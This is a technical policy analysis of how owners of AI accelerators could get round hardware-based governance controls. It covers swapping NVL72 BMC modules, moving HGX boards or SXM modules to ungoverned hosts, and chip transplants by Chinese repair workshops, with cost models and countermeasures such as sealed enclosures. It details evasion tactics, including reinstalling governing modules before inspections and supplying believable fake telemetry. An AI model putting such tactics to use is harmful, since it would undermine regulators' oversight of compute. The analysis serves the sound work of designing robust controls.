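An owner with a standard module from Nvidia or a server maker doesn't need to know the start-up order, because the module's firmware handles it. Someone developing a new controller would have more to do, but could build on existing work.

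Nvidia's engineers have published Linux support for the BMCs in both generations. *Add device tree for Nvidia's GB200NVL BMC* (Thai) contains a device tree of more than 1,100 lines for the GB200. A device tree lists the components attached to a processor so that Linux can use them. Huang (2026) submitted the equivalent for Vera Rubin, *Add device tree for NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC*, in July, a month before shipments began. Both BMCs are built around the ASPEED AST2600, which Supermicro also uses.

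Nvidia bases its controller firmware on the open-source OpenBMC project. Larabel reports in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* that the company contributes its changes back to the project and publishes documentation for its own version. The code and documentation don't amount to a finished controller for an NVL72, but they suggest that a competent server company could make one, and that Nvidia doesn't protect the machine by keeping the controller's functions secret.

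Nvidia has good reasons to be this open. Data-centre operators want to inspect and maintain the software that can switch off their machines, and many run OpenBMC on other servers. A regulator who wanted the start-up order to work as a barrier would have to ask Nvidia to hide it from its largest customers, who want to see it, and someone with a logic analyser could probably work it out anyway.

### The module that both sides can replace

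The BMC of an NVL72 tray is close to the DC-SCM standard for plug-in controllers. Petrie and Aarne note that its electrical interfaces match the standard and only its shape differs. NVIDIA says it made the card 10% smaller to save space. A standard card might therefore need some mechanical changes to fit, but a company that already makes DC-SCM cards would have most of the design.

This is the machine's most promising feature for a regulator, because Petrie and Aarne judge that such a module would be relatively easy to replace with a governing one. A site with 100,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks has 25,000 compute trays, so the regulator would need 25,000 new modules. That is a large order, but the modules are small circuit boards with cheap processors.

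The same design also helps the owner, who can remove the governing controller by swapping the original module back in, leaving every GPU, cold plate and NVLink cable in place. This restores the configuration Nvidia sold, so the machine loses no performance. Removing the controls from a thousand GPUs would require replacing about 250 modules, whereas relocating the same number of GPUs on HGX boards would require moving 125 heavy boards.

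The swap may be harder than the standard implies. On Lenovo's four-GPU GB200 tray, the tools and supplies for removing the DC-SCM include a handle for the GPU cold plates, a bracket for the water loop, thermal grease and a jig for the material that conducts heat from the chips. The technician apparently has to disturb the GPUs' cooling to reach the card, and careless work could damage a very expensive board.

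The module is simpler to replace on other machines. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* lists replacing the DC-SCM alongside replacing fans, batteries and drives. But the DGX B300 is an HGX-type server without Grace CPUs, and the equivalent manual for the DGX GB200 has no procedure for replacing the module. The best evidence of how hard the module is to remove from an NVL72 tray is therefore Petrie and Aarne's judgement and the fact that it is a separate part. Removing it is about as hard for the regulator's technicians as for the owner's, so making it harder to remove would also slow down the retrofit.

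#### Where the owner gets a standard module

If a regulator retrofits existing racks, the most likely source of a standard management module is the original one removed from the tray. The regulator would have to collect or destroy these modules and keep count of them. Data centres also hold spares for repairs, and GB200 machines outside the scheme contain identical parts. If racks leave the factory with governing modules, the owner would need to buy standard ones elsewhere. Axiado already sells cards that comply with version 2.0 of the DC-SCM standard, although it doesn't say that they fit an NVL72.

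The supply of modules would be difficult to control for long. A BMC card uses a common chip and many electronics companies could produce it, whereas the GPUs are scarce because very few factories can make them.

#### What stays when the module goes

The HMC is a separate controller that probably stays with the GPUs when the owner changes the BMC module, so a rule in its firmware might survive the swap. However, as on an HGX board, the HMC receives commands through the BMC. On the DGX GB200, an administrator can use the BMC to reset the HMC to factory settings, so a rule stored as an ordinary setting would last only until the next reset. To persist, the rule would have to be part of firmware that the owner couldn't downgrade.

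Controls could also be placed in the switch trays. Each has its own BMC and runs the software that sets up the NVLink network. If a version of that software required a licence to connect the GPUs, an owner who had replaced only the compute trays' BMCs would have 18 separate four-GPU computers instead of one group of 72. This might suit a rule aimed at large training runs, but it would not stop someone from running smaller models, and the owner could try to replace the nine switch-tray controllers as well.

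#### Putting the module back

Swapping the governing modules in place is also easier to conceal than removing a GPU board, because an inspector will still find the right number of racks, trays and GPUs. With some warning, the owner could reinstall the governing modules before the visit, and every module would then pass a check of its identity and firmware.

Remote reporting would expose the swap sooner, because a module removed from its tray can no longer send accurate readings from that tray. It stops reporting if it has no power, and if the owner keeps it running on a bench, someone has to supply believable readings for the GPUs' power and temperature. Petrie and Aarne's warning about false readings is especially relevant here, since the owner can study the module away from the machine for as long as needed. Modules that stop reporting, like missing accelerators, are easier to pass off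 as repairs a few at a time, and a coolant leak would be a plausible excuse in a liquid-cooled data centre.

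## What Chinese repair workshops show about skill and scale

Most of the improvised builds described so far involved one person and one machine. To move hundreds or thousands of accelerators and keep them running, an owner would need a workforce that can test and repair them without the manufacturer's help. China already has one. The United States has barred exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China since 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace those that reach the country anyway.

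### The repair firms

In July 2025, Reuters reported that around a dozen small companies in China were repairing these accelerators. The report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, relies mainly on two Shenzhen firms that declined to be named. Those two firms also gave Reuters the count of a dozen. Reuters doesn't place the other firms in Shenzhen, although some retellings do.

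| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | 15 years of repairing gaming GPUs | Renting out GPUs |
| Start of AI repairs | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Claimed volume | Up to 500 AI chips a month | Up to 200 a month |
| Claimed price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) | About 10% of the GPU's original price |
| Test area | A room with space for 256 servers | Not reported |

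The volumes and prices are the firms' own claims. The figure of 256 servers comes from the larger firm's advertising and is the room's capacity, not a count of the servers in it. The repair volumes are believable, even though a repair business has an interest in looking busy. According to TweakTown's *RTX 4090s are still melting*, the independent shop NorthridgeFix was repairing 200 RTX 4090 gaming cards a month, although a melted power connector is a simpler fault than most of those in an H100.

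TechRadar's headline, *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*, goes well beyond what Reuters found. A dozen firms each repairing 200 to 500 chips a month would handle 29,000 to 72,000 a year, but nobody has shown that the other ten firms are as large as the two that spoke to Reuters.

The firms test software, repair fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* adds that they can probably replace power components, mend damaged pins and resolder the GPU package to its board. A cracked chip, or a package whose internal layers have separated, is beyond repair. This assessment is the writer's technical judgement, not something the firms told Reuters.

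Customers evidently find restricted Nvidia chips worth repairing, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Thubron, in *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, put the black-market price of an H100 at $45,000 to $53,000, so even the larger firm's most expensive repair costs only about 6% as much as a replacement.

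No later report appears to have updated the firms' volumes, but the incentive to repair old hardware has grown. In June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze.

### What the repairs show about relocation

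Repairing a GPU differs from relocating it, and the repairs provide no evidence about whether an A100 or H100 will run without a BMC, or whether someone could defeat a lock between the two. Reuters does not mention BMCs. The larger firm built its test room to imitate its customers' data centres, so the servers there are probably ordinary ones with ordinary BMCs. The customers' machines were not running a regulator's software either.

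The Chinese repair workshops show that people outside Nvidia's service network can find a fault in an A100 or H100, fix it and check the repair in a working server. If customers send in GPUs without their servers, as the per-GPU pricing suggests, each repaired GPU has already run in a second host without Nvidia's permission. That host probably had an ordinary BMC, which would also suit an owner trying to escape the controls.

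The workshops may matter most after the accelerators have been moved, because an owner who moves them in breach of a treaty can't send them back under warranty. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 170 to 420 repairs a month, which the larger firm says it could handle alone. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 1,700 to 4,200 a month, enough to keep most of the dozen firms busy even if they were all as large as the two in Shenzhen.

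All of this concerns older accelerators. Traders told Reuters in 2025 that demand was moving to the B200, but the report doesn't describe anyone repairing one. Rack-scale machines have since reached China. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* relays a Bloomberg report that a GB300 NVL72 rack and a GB200 server were in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg found them in financial documents, which listed the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). How they got there is unclear. If Nvidia can't service them, people in Shanghai will have to learn to maintain them without its help, including the rack's liquid cooling.

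### Moving a chip to a new circuit board

Chinese factories already transplant bare chips, the deepest form of relocation, though they do it with gaming cards and not to escape any controls. A top gaming card is too thick to pack tightly into a server, and its fans push hot air around inside the case. So the factories move the GPU and memory to a thinner board with a blower, a fan that drives the hot air out of the back.

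Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described one such factory soon after the United States added the RTX 4090 to its export ban in October 2023. The work has since become more industrial. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* draws on a video by Ajian Talk, posted on the Chinese site Bilibili, that shows the production line of CT, a Shenzhen company that converts the newer RTX 5090. Workers first test each card and reject faulty ones. They then use professional soldering equipment to move the chips to CT's custom board, and run the finished card for 24 hours. Up to eight of these cards fit in one server.

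Some factories also enlarge the memory. The RTX 4090 normally has 24 gigabytes, and a replacement board with room for twice as many memory chips raises this to 48. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes how VIK-on, a Russian technician, did the soldering himself.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| New board with most parts fitted, and a cooler | $142 |
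| Twelve extra memory chips at $24 each | $288 |
| RTX 4090 at its original list price | $1,599 |
| Total | $2,029 |
| Typical price of a finished 48-gigabyte card in China | $3,320 |

Designing the $142 board took a good electronics engineer, but after that any technician with the right tools and steady hands could buy one and move a chip. The V100 adapters spread in much the same way, with one difficult design followed by cheap copies.

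#### How many, and how reliably

Nobody has published a failure rate for these transplants. CT's 24-hour test should catch cards that fail at once, but it reveals little about how the rest will perform after a year. In Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, a reviewer who took apart a rebuilt card judged its board well designed. Data centres have also used such cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* relays a DigiTimes report that some centres with spare capacity were refurbishing 48-gigabyte cards and selling them as new, for up to $5,500.

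The number of conversions is equally uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* (October 2026) suggests that factories across China "probably" convert thousands of RTX 5090s a day. This is a guess from leaked footage, and it looks high, since even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Chinese technology firms buy just over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs a year for AI, and many of those were models Nvidia may legally sell in China. A total in the tens or hundreds of thousands a year seems more likely, which would still be a large industry.

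Claims about the newest conversions need more caution. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported a listing for an RTX 5090 with three times its normal memory, at under $4,000. An unmodified card cost more than that, so the seller would have lost money on every sale. A Russian-language report, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти*, describes another offer, open only to companies that sign a confidentiality agreement. The seller's photograph shows only half the memory chips the card would need, and nobody has independently confirmed that the card works. VIK-on thinks the main obstacle may be the card's firmware, not the soldering.

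### Whether the skill carries over to an H100

On a gaming card, the memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU. An A100 or H100 instead has high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the logic die. Epoch AI describes these as the two core components of an AI chip, with the logic die doing the computing and the memory holding the data. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the thousands of connections between them.

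This makes a transplant simpler in one way. The technician moves a single package instead of a GPU and a dozen or more memory chips, and the new board doesn't need the fast, delicate wiring between processor and memory. But the package is large, and its layers expand by different amounts when heated. If they separate during soldering, the GPU and its memory are both lost. At Thubron's prices, each percentage point of failure rate would cost an owner of H100s about $500 per GPU in the batch.

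The board must also supply the chip with enough stable power. CT's boards supply an RTX 5090 with up to 600 watts, not far short of the H100 module's 700, so the same engineers could probably handle an H100's power needs. A B200's 1,000 watts would be harder. The larger obstacle is a lack of design experience. Companies such as Zotac and Palit sell their own versions of Nvidia's gaming cards, so plenty of engineers know how to build a board around those chips. The rebuilt RTX 4090's board strongly resembles boards from the previous generation, so its designer may not have started from scratch. But Nvidia's SXM format is proprietary, and there is no public evidence that anyone else has made a board for a bare H100 package.

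There is little published evidence of repair work on the chip packages themselves. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) is based on visits to Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of export-controlled GPUs. One man the reporters met thought that removing a GPU and renewing its solder was no big deal. But the shops also add memory, which suggests that they work on gaming cards, since an H100's memory is inside its package. An undated Japanese advertisement, *Datacenter GPU Repair*, advertises replacement of individual memory stacks on the H100 and H200. That would be much harder than resoldering the whole package, and the advertisement contains no proof that the service can do it.

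The best Chinese workshops could probably move an H100 package to a new board if someone gave them the board. Few owners would have a reason to ask, because moving the complete SXM module takes far less skill. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* lists the tools as a torque screwdriver, a long bit and a positioning jig, although Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* reserves the job for technicians the company has certified. Transplanting the package only makes sense if the module's own board contains a check that the owner wants to avoid.

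That possibility is a concern for any plan to put a guarantee processor on the accelerator's board, because an industry already exists that moves chips from one board to another. The processor would be safer inside the package, or paired with a chip that won't run without it.

### One module, hundreds, or tens of thousands

How much of this matters depends on who is trying to escape.

| | Hobbyist with one module | Firm with hundreds of GPUs | State-backed programme with tens of thousands |
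|---|---|---|---|
| Closest published example | V100s on adapters in home PCs | The Shenzhen repair firms, which test GPUs in servers of their own | None |
| Most practical escape | An adapter that someone else designed | Compatible servers, bought new or used | New controllers for the existing servers, or hosts built to order |
| Moving chips to new boards | Possible for gaming cards, with a ready-made board and a skilled technician | Routine for gaming cards, unproven for H100s | Could pay for the missing H100 board design |
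| Main difficulty | Getting newer modules to work at all | Finding enough hosts, and explaining the missing GPUs | Secrecy, electricity and time |

The hobbyist depends on other people's designs and can tolerate faults that would ruin a business. One relocated V100, or even one H100, also provides too little computing power to undermine a treaty.

A firm with hundreds of GPUs is the best placed to solve its problem. For 500 GPUs on HGX boards, it needs 63 chassis, which it might well find on the used market. It doesn't have to design anything, and its staff need be no more skilled than those of the repair firms. If it lacks those skills, it can hire a workshop, since repairing Nvidia GPUs is legal in China.

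A state could pay for any missing engineering and has access to the same workshops. Public tenders show that the Chinese government and military have bought export-controlled Nvidia chips. Large legal stocks are also growing. According to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s in August 2026, for use only in Hong Kong, and the United States allows each company to acquire 100,000.

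Moving whole boards would take a manageable amount of labour. A programme with 50,000 GPUs on HGX boards would have 6,250 boards to move. If two technicians could move four boards a day, a hundred technicians would finish in about a month. Transplanting the 50,000 chips individually would take much longer. A workshop that managed 500 a month would need more than eight years, and a dozen such workshops would need more than eight months.

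Hosts and electricity are harder to arrange than labour. The programme would need 6,250 compatible chassis and about 43 megawatts for the boards alone, at a site that foreign intelligence services hadn't noticed. A state would probably leave the GPUs where they were and replace the controllers, as the owner of an NVL72 rack might. It already has the building, cooling and power there, and it wouldn't need a secret site if it breached the controls openly.

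## What leaving a governed server costs in each case

The cheapest way to escape a governed server's controls depends mostly on whether the owner's work needs the fast links between GPUs. If it does, the owner can move a whole board of GPUs to another server, or keep the server and change its management controller.

| Unit moved | Substitute host | Links between GPUs | Public evidence | Main cost |
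|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole HGX board | Chassis for that generation of board | Kept | Strong with an ordinary BMC, none without one | Chassis |
| PCIe card | Server with a slot, power and airflow | Kept if the bridges fit | Strong, since makers sell the cards separately | A share of an ordinary server |
| SXM module | Adapter, power supply and computer | Lost | Good for the V100, very thin for the A100 and H100 | Slower joint training |
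| AMD's eight-module OAM board | Chassis with enough power | Kept | Supported servers only | Chassis |
| Single OAM module | New board and a computer | Mostly lost in groups of eight | Public specification, no known build | Designing the board |
| GH200 superchip | 48-volt supply and cooling | Link to its own CPU kept | One home conversion, and workstations on sale | Cooling |
| One NVL72 compute tray | Power and pumped coolant | Lost | None | Lost NVLink |
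| Nothing but the BMC modules of an NVL72 rack | None | Kept | Inference from public documents | Damage to the trays |
| Bare chip | New circuit board and a computer | Lost | Routine for gaming cards, unproven for the H100 | Board design and ruined chips |

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger build than the hobbyists' machines, with 16 servers made entirely from second-hand parts. They held 128 V100 modules on four-GPU boards that kept their NVLink connections, and the cluster ran for a year. The hosts used ordinary two-CPU server boards, which normally have a BMC, so the build is good evidence that a cheap host can run these modules, but not that a host without a BMC can.

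### What the rest of the server costs

The price of the substitute host matters most when an owner moves a whole board. *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023) puts the price of an eight-GPU DGX H100 at about $270,000. BestHub's *Why AI Servers Outperform Traditional Servers* gives cost shares that probably come from the same breakdown, so it isn't independent confirmation.

| Part of a DGX H100 | Share of the price | Amount |
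|---|---|---|
| GPUs, apparently with their board and switches | 72.6% | $194,900 |
| Memory | 4.2% | $11,300 |
| CPUs | 1.9% | $5,100 |
| Everything else, including Nvidia's markup on the whole server | 21.3% | $57,200 |
| Total | 100% | $268,495 |

By this breakdown, everything except the GPUs costs about $74,000. More recent prices give a similar figure. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites August 2026 estimates of $25,000 to $31,000 for one H100 and $250,000 to $320,000 for an eight-GPU server, which leaves $50,000 to $72,000 for the rest.

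Memory has become much more expensive since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives a contract price of $12 to $16 per gigabyte for DDR5, the type used in these servers. At that price, the 2 terabytes in a DGX H100 would cost $25,000 to $33,000, and the whole host $87,000 to $95,000. But an owner moving the GPUs can also take the memory, CPUs and network cards from the old server.

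A new chassis may be hard to buy without a GPU board. Supermicro's shop page for a B300 server, *SYS-822GS-NB3RT-01-G2 8U Rackmount X14 DP Gold Series GPU SuperServer*, lists the GPU board as a separate component but offers the machine as a preconfigured whole. Supermicro also reviews each order and requires on-site service, so a covert owner would probably look for a used chassis.

### A simple model

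The extra cost of relocation for each accelerator is

C = (H + L)/n + fP

where H is the price of the substitute host, L is the labour, n is the number of accelerators the host holds, f is the share of accelerators ruined in the move, and P is the price of one accelerator. The cost per unit of useful computing is

(P + C)/u

where u is the share of the original throughput that the accelerators keep. The owner has already paid P, but it still belongs in the calculation because the owner could sell the accelerator instead.

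The example uses H100s. TRG Datacenters' *NVIDIA H100 Price* lists an eight-GPU board at $216,000, exactly eight times its price for one GPU, so 8P is a fair estimate for the whole board. For the separated modules, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic budgets, lists an eight-GPU server at $10,673 without the GPUs.

| Value | Whole HGX board | Eight modules on adapters |
|---|---|---|
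| P | $28,000, the middle of Laurent's range | $28,000 |
| H | $74,000, from the DGX H100 breakdown | $18,700: the quoted server plus $8,000 (assumed) for adapters, power and cooling |
| L | $2,000 (assumed) | $4,000 (assumed) |
| n | 8 | 8 |
| f | 1% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) |
| u | 100% (assumed, because the links move too) | 40%, 71% or 100%, depending on the work |

The first two values of u for the modules come from the earlier estimate for training over PCIe 4.0, with frequent and less frequent gradient exchanges. The third is for models that fit on one GPU and assumes that the adapters supply full power.

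For the whole board, C is (74,000 + 2,000)/8 + 0.01 × 28,000, or $9,780. That is 35% of the accelerator's price and brings the cost per unit of useful computing to $37,780.

For the separated modules, C is (18,700 + 4,000)/8 + 0.05 × 28,000, or about $4,240 per accelerator, less than half the cost of moving the whole board. But at 40% of the original throughput, each unit of useful computing costs about $80,600, more than twice as much as with the whole board.

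| Cost per unit of useful computing | f = 0 | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board, u = 100% | $37,500 | $38,900 | $43,100 |
| Separated modules, u = 100% | $30,800 | $32,200 | $36,400 |
| Separated modules, u = 71% | $43,400 | $45,400 | $51,300 |
| Separated modules, u = 40% | $77,100 | $80,600 | $91,100 |

Lost throughput raises the cost much more than breakage does. If the owner ruins a fifth of the separated modules, the cost rises by 18%, but a fall in throughput from 100% to 40% multiplies it by 2.5. (The formula slightly understates the cost of heavy breakage because it includes the cost of the ruined accelerators but not their lost output.) With the example values, separating the modules is cheaper than moving the board only if the modules keep more than about 85% of their throughput.

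The adapter cost is the least certain number here because nobody has published a test of an H100 on an adapter. If adapters, power and cooling cost $5,000 per module instead of the assumed $1,000, C would rise to about $8,240, still less than for the whole board. Developing the first working adapter would cost extra, and that could be prohibitive for an owner with only eight modules.

### Why the price of a host is a weak deterrent

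If the part moved to a new host makes up a share s of the server's price, replacing everything else costs (1 − s)/s times the value of that part. For the DGX H100, s is 72.6%, so a complete new host costs 38% as much as the GPUs. For eight H100 cards at $30,000 each, the price quoted in *$100K or 100 Days*, s is 96%, so the host costs about 4% as much as the cards.

An owner moving 1,000 H100s on 125 boards out of governed servers would spend about $9.5 million on hosts and labour. The GPUs are worth $28 million, and buying another 1,000 in new servers would cost about $37 million, if the owner could find a seller. An owner who badly wants to do something that the controller forbids will probably pay the $9.5 million.

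Scarcity makes the host an even smaller part of the cost. According to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from spring 2026 carried by The Standard, an eight-GPU B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China. If the parts outside the GPU board make up 27.4% of the American price, as in the DGX H100, they cost about $151,000. At that same price in both countries, a new host would cost 38% as much as the board in the United States and 18% as much in China.

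In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported server prices of up to $3.4 million. At $3 million, the same host would cost about 5% as much as the board. These prices are less certain because nobody had independently verified the listings and some sellers may be scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

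Old accelerators are the exception, because the other parts can cost more than the GPUs. In March 2026, the 128 V100s in the cluster that Cao and colleagues built would have cost $7,680 out of about $22,000 for the complete system. The other parts, even second-hand, would have cost nearly twice as much as the GPUs. That is still only $112 per GPU, which wouldn't deter anyone, but V100s are too slow to worry a regulator much. In one test with a 70-billion-parameter model, all 128 together produced 1,512 tokens a second, while eight H100s produced 19,885.

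### Integrated systems

In an NVL72 rack, almost all of the value is in the compute trays. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investment firm's guide, puts their share at about 90% of the system's cost. The relation then gives 11%, so replacing everything around the trays would be relatively cheap. For a GB300 rack at Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $4 million, relayed by Tom's Hardware, it would cost $400,000, or about $5,600 per GPU. (Wing VC cites reported prices of $6 million or more for the same rack, so these figures are rough.)

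But the governing BMCs are inside the trays, so the cost that matters is that of replacing those modules.

If a module costs $1,000 and fitting it costs another $1,000 (both assumed), the total is $2,000 per four-GPU tray. Dividing the value of the compute trays among the GPUs gives a P of about $50,000. At an assumed f of 1%, C is 2,000/4 + 0.01 × 50,000, or $1,000 per GPU, which is 2% of P. At 5%, C rises to $3,000, mostly because of accidental damage. These figures assume that a standard module works in a tray built for a governing one, which no public test has shown.

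For these machines, s in the formula has to be the value of everything the owner keeps, not just the GPUs, as a share of the price. Morgan Stanley puts the newer Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, and its 72 GPUs, at $55,000 each, account for only about half of that. But an owner who changes just the BMC modules also keeps the CPUs, memory and switches.

The size of the unit matters more than the price of the module. An owner of H100s can try the move with one $28,000 module, but the unit for GB300s is a compute tray worth about $200,000, and a single mistake could ruin all four of its GPUs. Converting all 18 compute trays in a rack would cost $36,000 in modules and fitting, less than 1% of the rack's price.

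Removing a single tray looks much less attractive. If we assume that power, cooling, labour and a new BMC module cost $22,000, that the tray keeps half its throughput, and that f is 1%, then C is $6,000 and a unit of useful computing costs $112,000, compared with $51,000 for changing the modules in the rack. Removing a single tray makes sense mainly for work that hardly uses NVLink, or for an owner who could get only one tray.

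### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula treats relocation as a single purchase, but some of the larger costs come later or arise only when the owner has many accelerators. One is the network equipment between servers, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) both put at 19% of a cluster's hardware cost. In the HGX example, a new network would add about $8,700 per GPU, nearly as much as the host. An owner who reuses the old network equipment avoids most of this cost.

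#### Time

Idle accelerators lose their owners money. Epoch AI's model of a large data centre spreads the purchase price of servers over their working life at 24% a year. At that rate, a $300,000 server left idle for a month wastes $6,000, or $750 per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour, or about $1,600 a month.

The total cost of moving accelerators grows with their number, but the cost per accelerator doesn't have to. An owner can move the boards in batches and keep the rest running until they are moved. Delay is a bigger problem for a training run that needs every GPU at once, or for an owner who has to finish before other governments respond.

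#### Warranty and support

An owner who moves accelerators in breach of a treaty will probably lose the manufacturer's help. Nvidia usually replaces faulty GPUs under a three-year warranty, according to industry sources in the BNN Bloomberg report on Chinese repairs. Exxact, an American server seller, quoted $413,237 for a B300 server in October 2025, including three years of parts and labour. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* lists three years of business support.

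The repair firms' prices give a rough value for the lost warranty. A GPU that needs repair every two to five years would need 0.6 to 1.5 repairs in three years. At $1,400 to $2,800 each, those repairs would cost about $840 to $4,200, or 3% to 15% of the price of an H100. GPUs beyond repair would add to this cost.

Repairs grow in proportion to the number of accelerators, but a team with the expertise to diagnose faults in 100 servers doesn't need to be ten times larger for 1,000. Losing support is therefore hardest on a small firm, unless it can hire a repair workshop.

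#### Spare parts and reliability

Cao and colleagues tested their used GPUs before installing them and kept 10% more than they needed. In the HGX example, the same margin would add about $3,800 per working accelerator. An owner with only one board can't get a 10% margin by buying whole boards, and must either accept interruptions or keep individual spare modules.

Over the year, the 128-GPU cluster had 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures, in five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues describe this as a 6.25% annual device failure rate, but the rate for GPUs alone was under 1%. The second-hand hosts were less reliable than the GPUs, so an owner who buys cheaper hosts may spend some of the savings on replacing them.

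Interruptions waste a larger share of time in larger training runs. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 4,500 incidents a year, or 12 a day. Assuming each incident stopped the whole run for half an hour, the cluster would lose about 26% of its time, while a run on 128 GPUs would lose 0.3%. The total computing time lost grows with the square of the number of GPUs, because a larger run has proportionally more incidents and each one leaves proportionally more GPUs waiting. With u at 74%, the cost per unit of useful computing for HGX boards would rise from $37,780 to about $51,000.

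This overstates the penalty for relocation, because governed clusters also have faults and only the extra faults should be counted. The rate also comes from old V100s running inference, where the other GPUs can usually keep working when one stops. Nobody has published a comparable figure for relocated H100s.

Integrated systems can be unreliable even with support. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that, as of August 2025, the copper NVLink connections in GB200 racks still weren't very reliable after long testing and the tools for finding faults in them were inadequate, though they expected both to improve. An owner who moves the rack has to get these connections working again without Nvidia's help.

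#### Legal risk

No treaty of this kind exists, so its penalties are unknown, but export controls offer a comparison. The Standard's sources partly attribute the rise in Chinese B300 prices to the American prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, and say that many Chinese companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of sanctions. A B300 server then cost about $450,000 more in China than in the United States, or $56,000 more per GPU. Strong demand explains some of that gap, but even a fifth of the per-GPU difference would exceed the cost of moving an H100 on its board.

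The expected loss from confiscation grows with the number of accelerators moved. If an owner has an assumed 10% chance of being caught and losing every relocated H100, the expected loss is $2,800 per H100. The true chance depends on inspections and reporting, and probably rises as more people, sites and missing GPUs are involved.

A fixed fine deters the owner of 100 GPUs much more than the owner of 10,000, because the benefit of escaping grows with the number of accelerators and the fine doesn't. In the HGX example, the expected penalty would have to be $9,780 per accelerator to double the cost of relocation. If the owner has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty itself would have to be $97,800 per accelerator.

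## Ways to keep accelerators and their controllers together

Moving accelerators costs much less than the accelerators are worth, so a regulator can't rely on the expense to deter owners. The regulator has to make removal difficult, detect it quickly, or make the accelerator useless in its new host. Enclosures, inspections, locks inside the chip and location software could each do part of this, but only inspections and location software are in use today, and only to enforce export controls.

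### Sealing the server

The most direct remedy is to put the accelerators and their governing controller in the same secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to an entire data centre. To prevent accelerators from being moved to ungoverned servers, the boundary has to include the part that enforces the rule.

| Boundary around | Controls it keeps with the GPUs | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
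|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Those in the chip | An attacker needs advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam | The casing must be very thin or let a lot of heat through |
| A module or GPU baseboard | Those on that board, including the HMC on an HGX board | Technicians can replace the sealed board as a unit | The host BMC stays outside |
| A server or compute tray | Those in the BMC and HMC | It needs little tailoring to a particular accelerator | Air or coolant has to pass through the casing |
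| A rack | Those in every tray, including the switch trays | It can follow standard rack dimensions | Some part inside will often need repair |

To keep accelerators under a rule in the BMC, a seal therefore has to enclose at least the whole server, or the compute tray in an NVL72 rack. Sealing the tray would also stop the owner from swapping its plug-in controller.

Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, but an attacker who opens one reaches every GPU inside. If opening an enclosure undetected cost $50,000, it would add $50,000 to the attacker's cost per GPU for individually sealed modules, $6,250 for an eight-GPU server and about $700 for an NVL72 rack. Only the $50,000 is large compared with the price of an H100.

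Cooling makes the casing harder to build. Air-cooled servers need openings, through which an attacker might insert a tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. In a liquid-cooled system, the coolant inside the enclosure could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

#### Showing tampering or responding to it

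A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. It can rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras, like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and data centres usually have cameras already. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it should be faster to develop than one that does. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would have to defeat the seals on many servers without leaving a trace on any that an inspector later examined.

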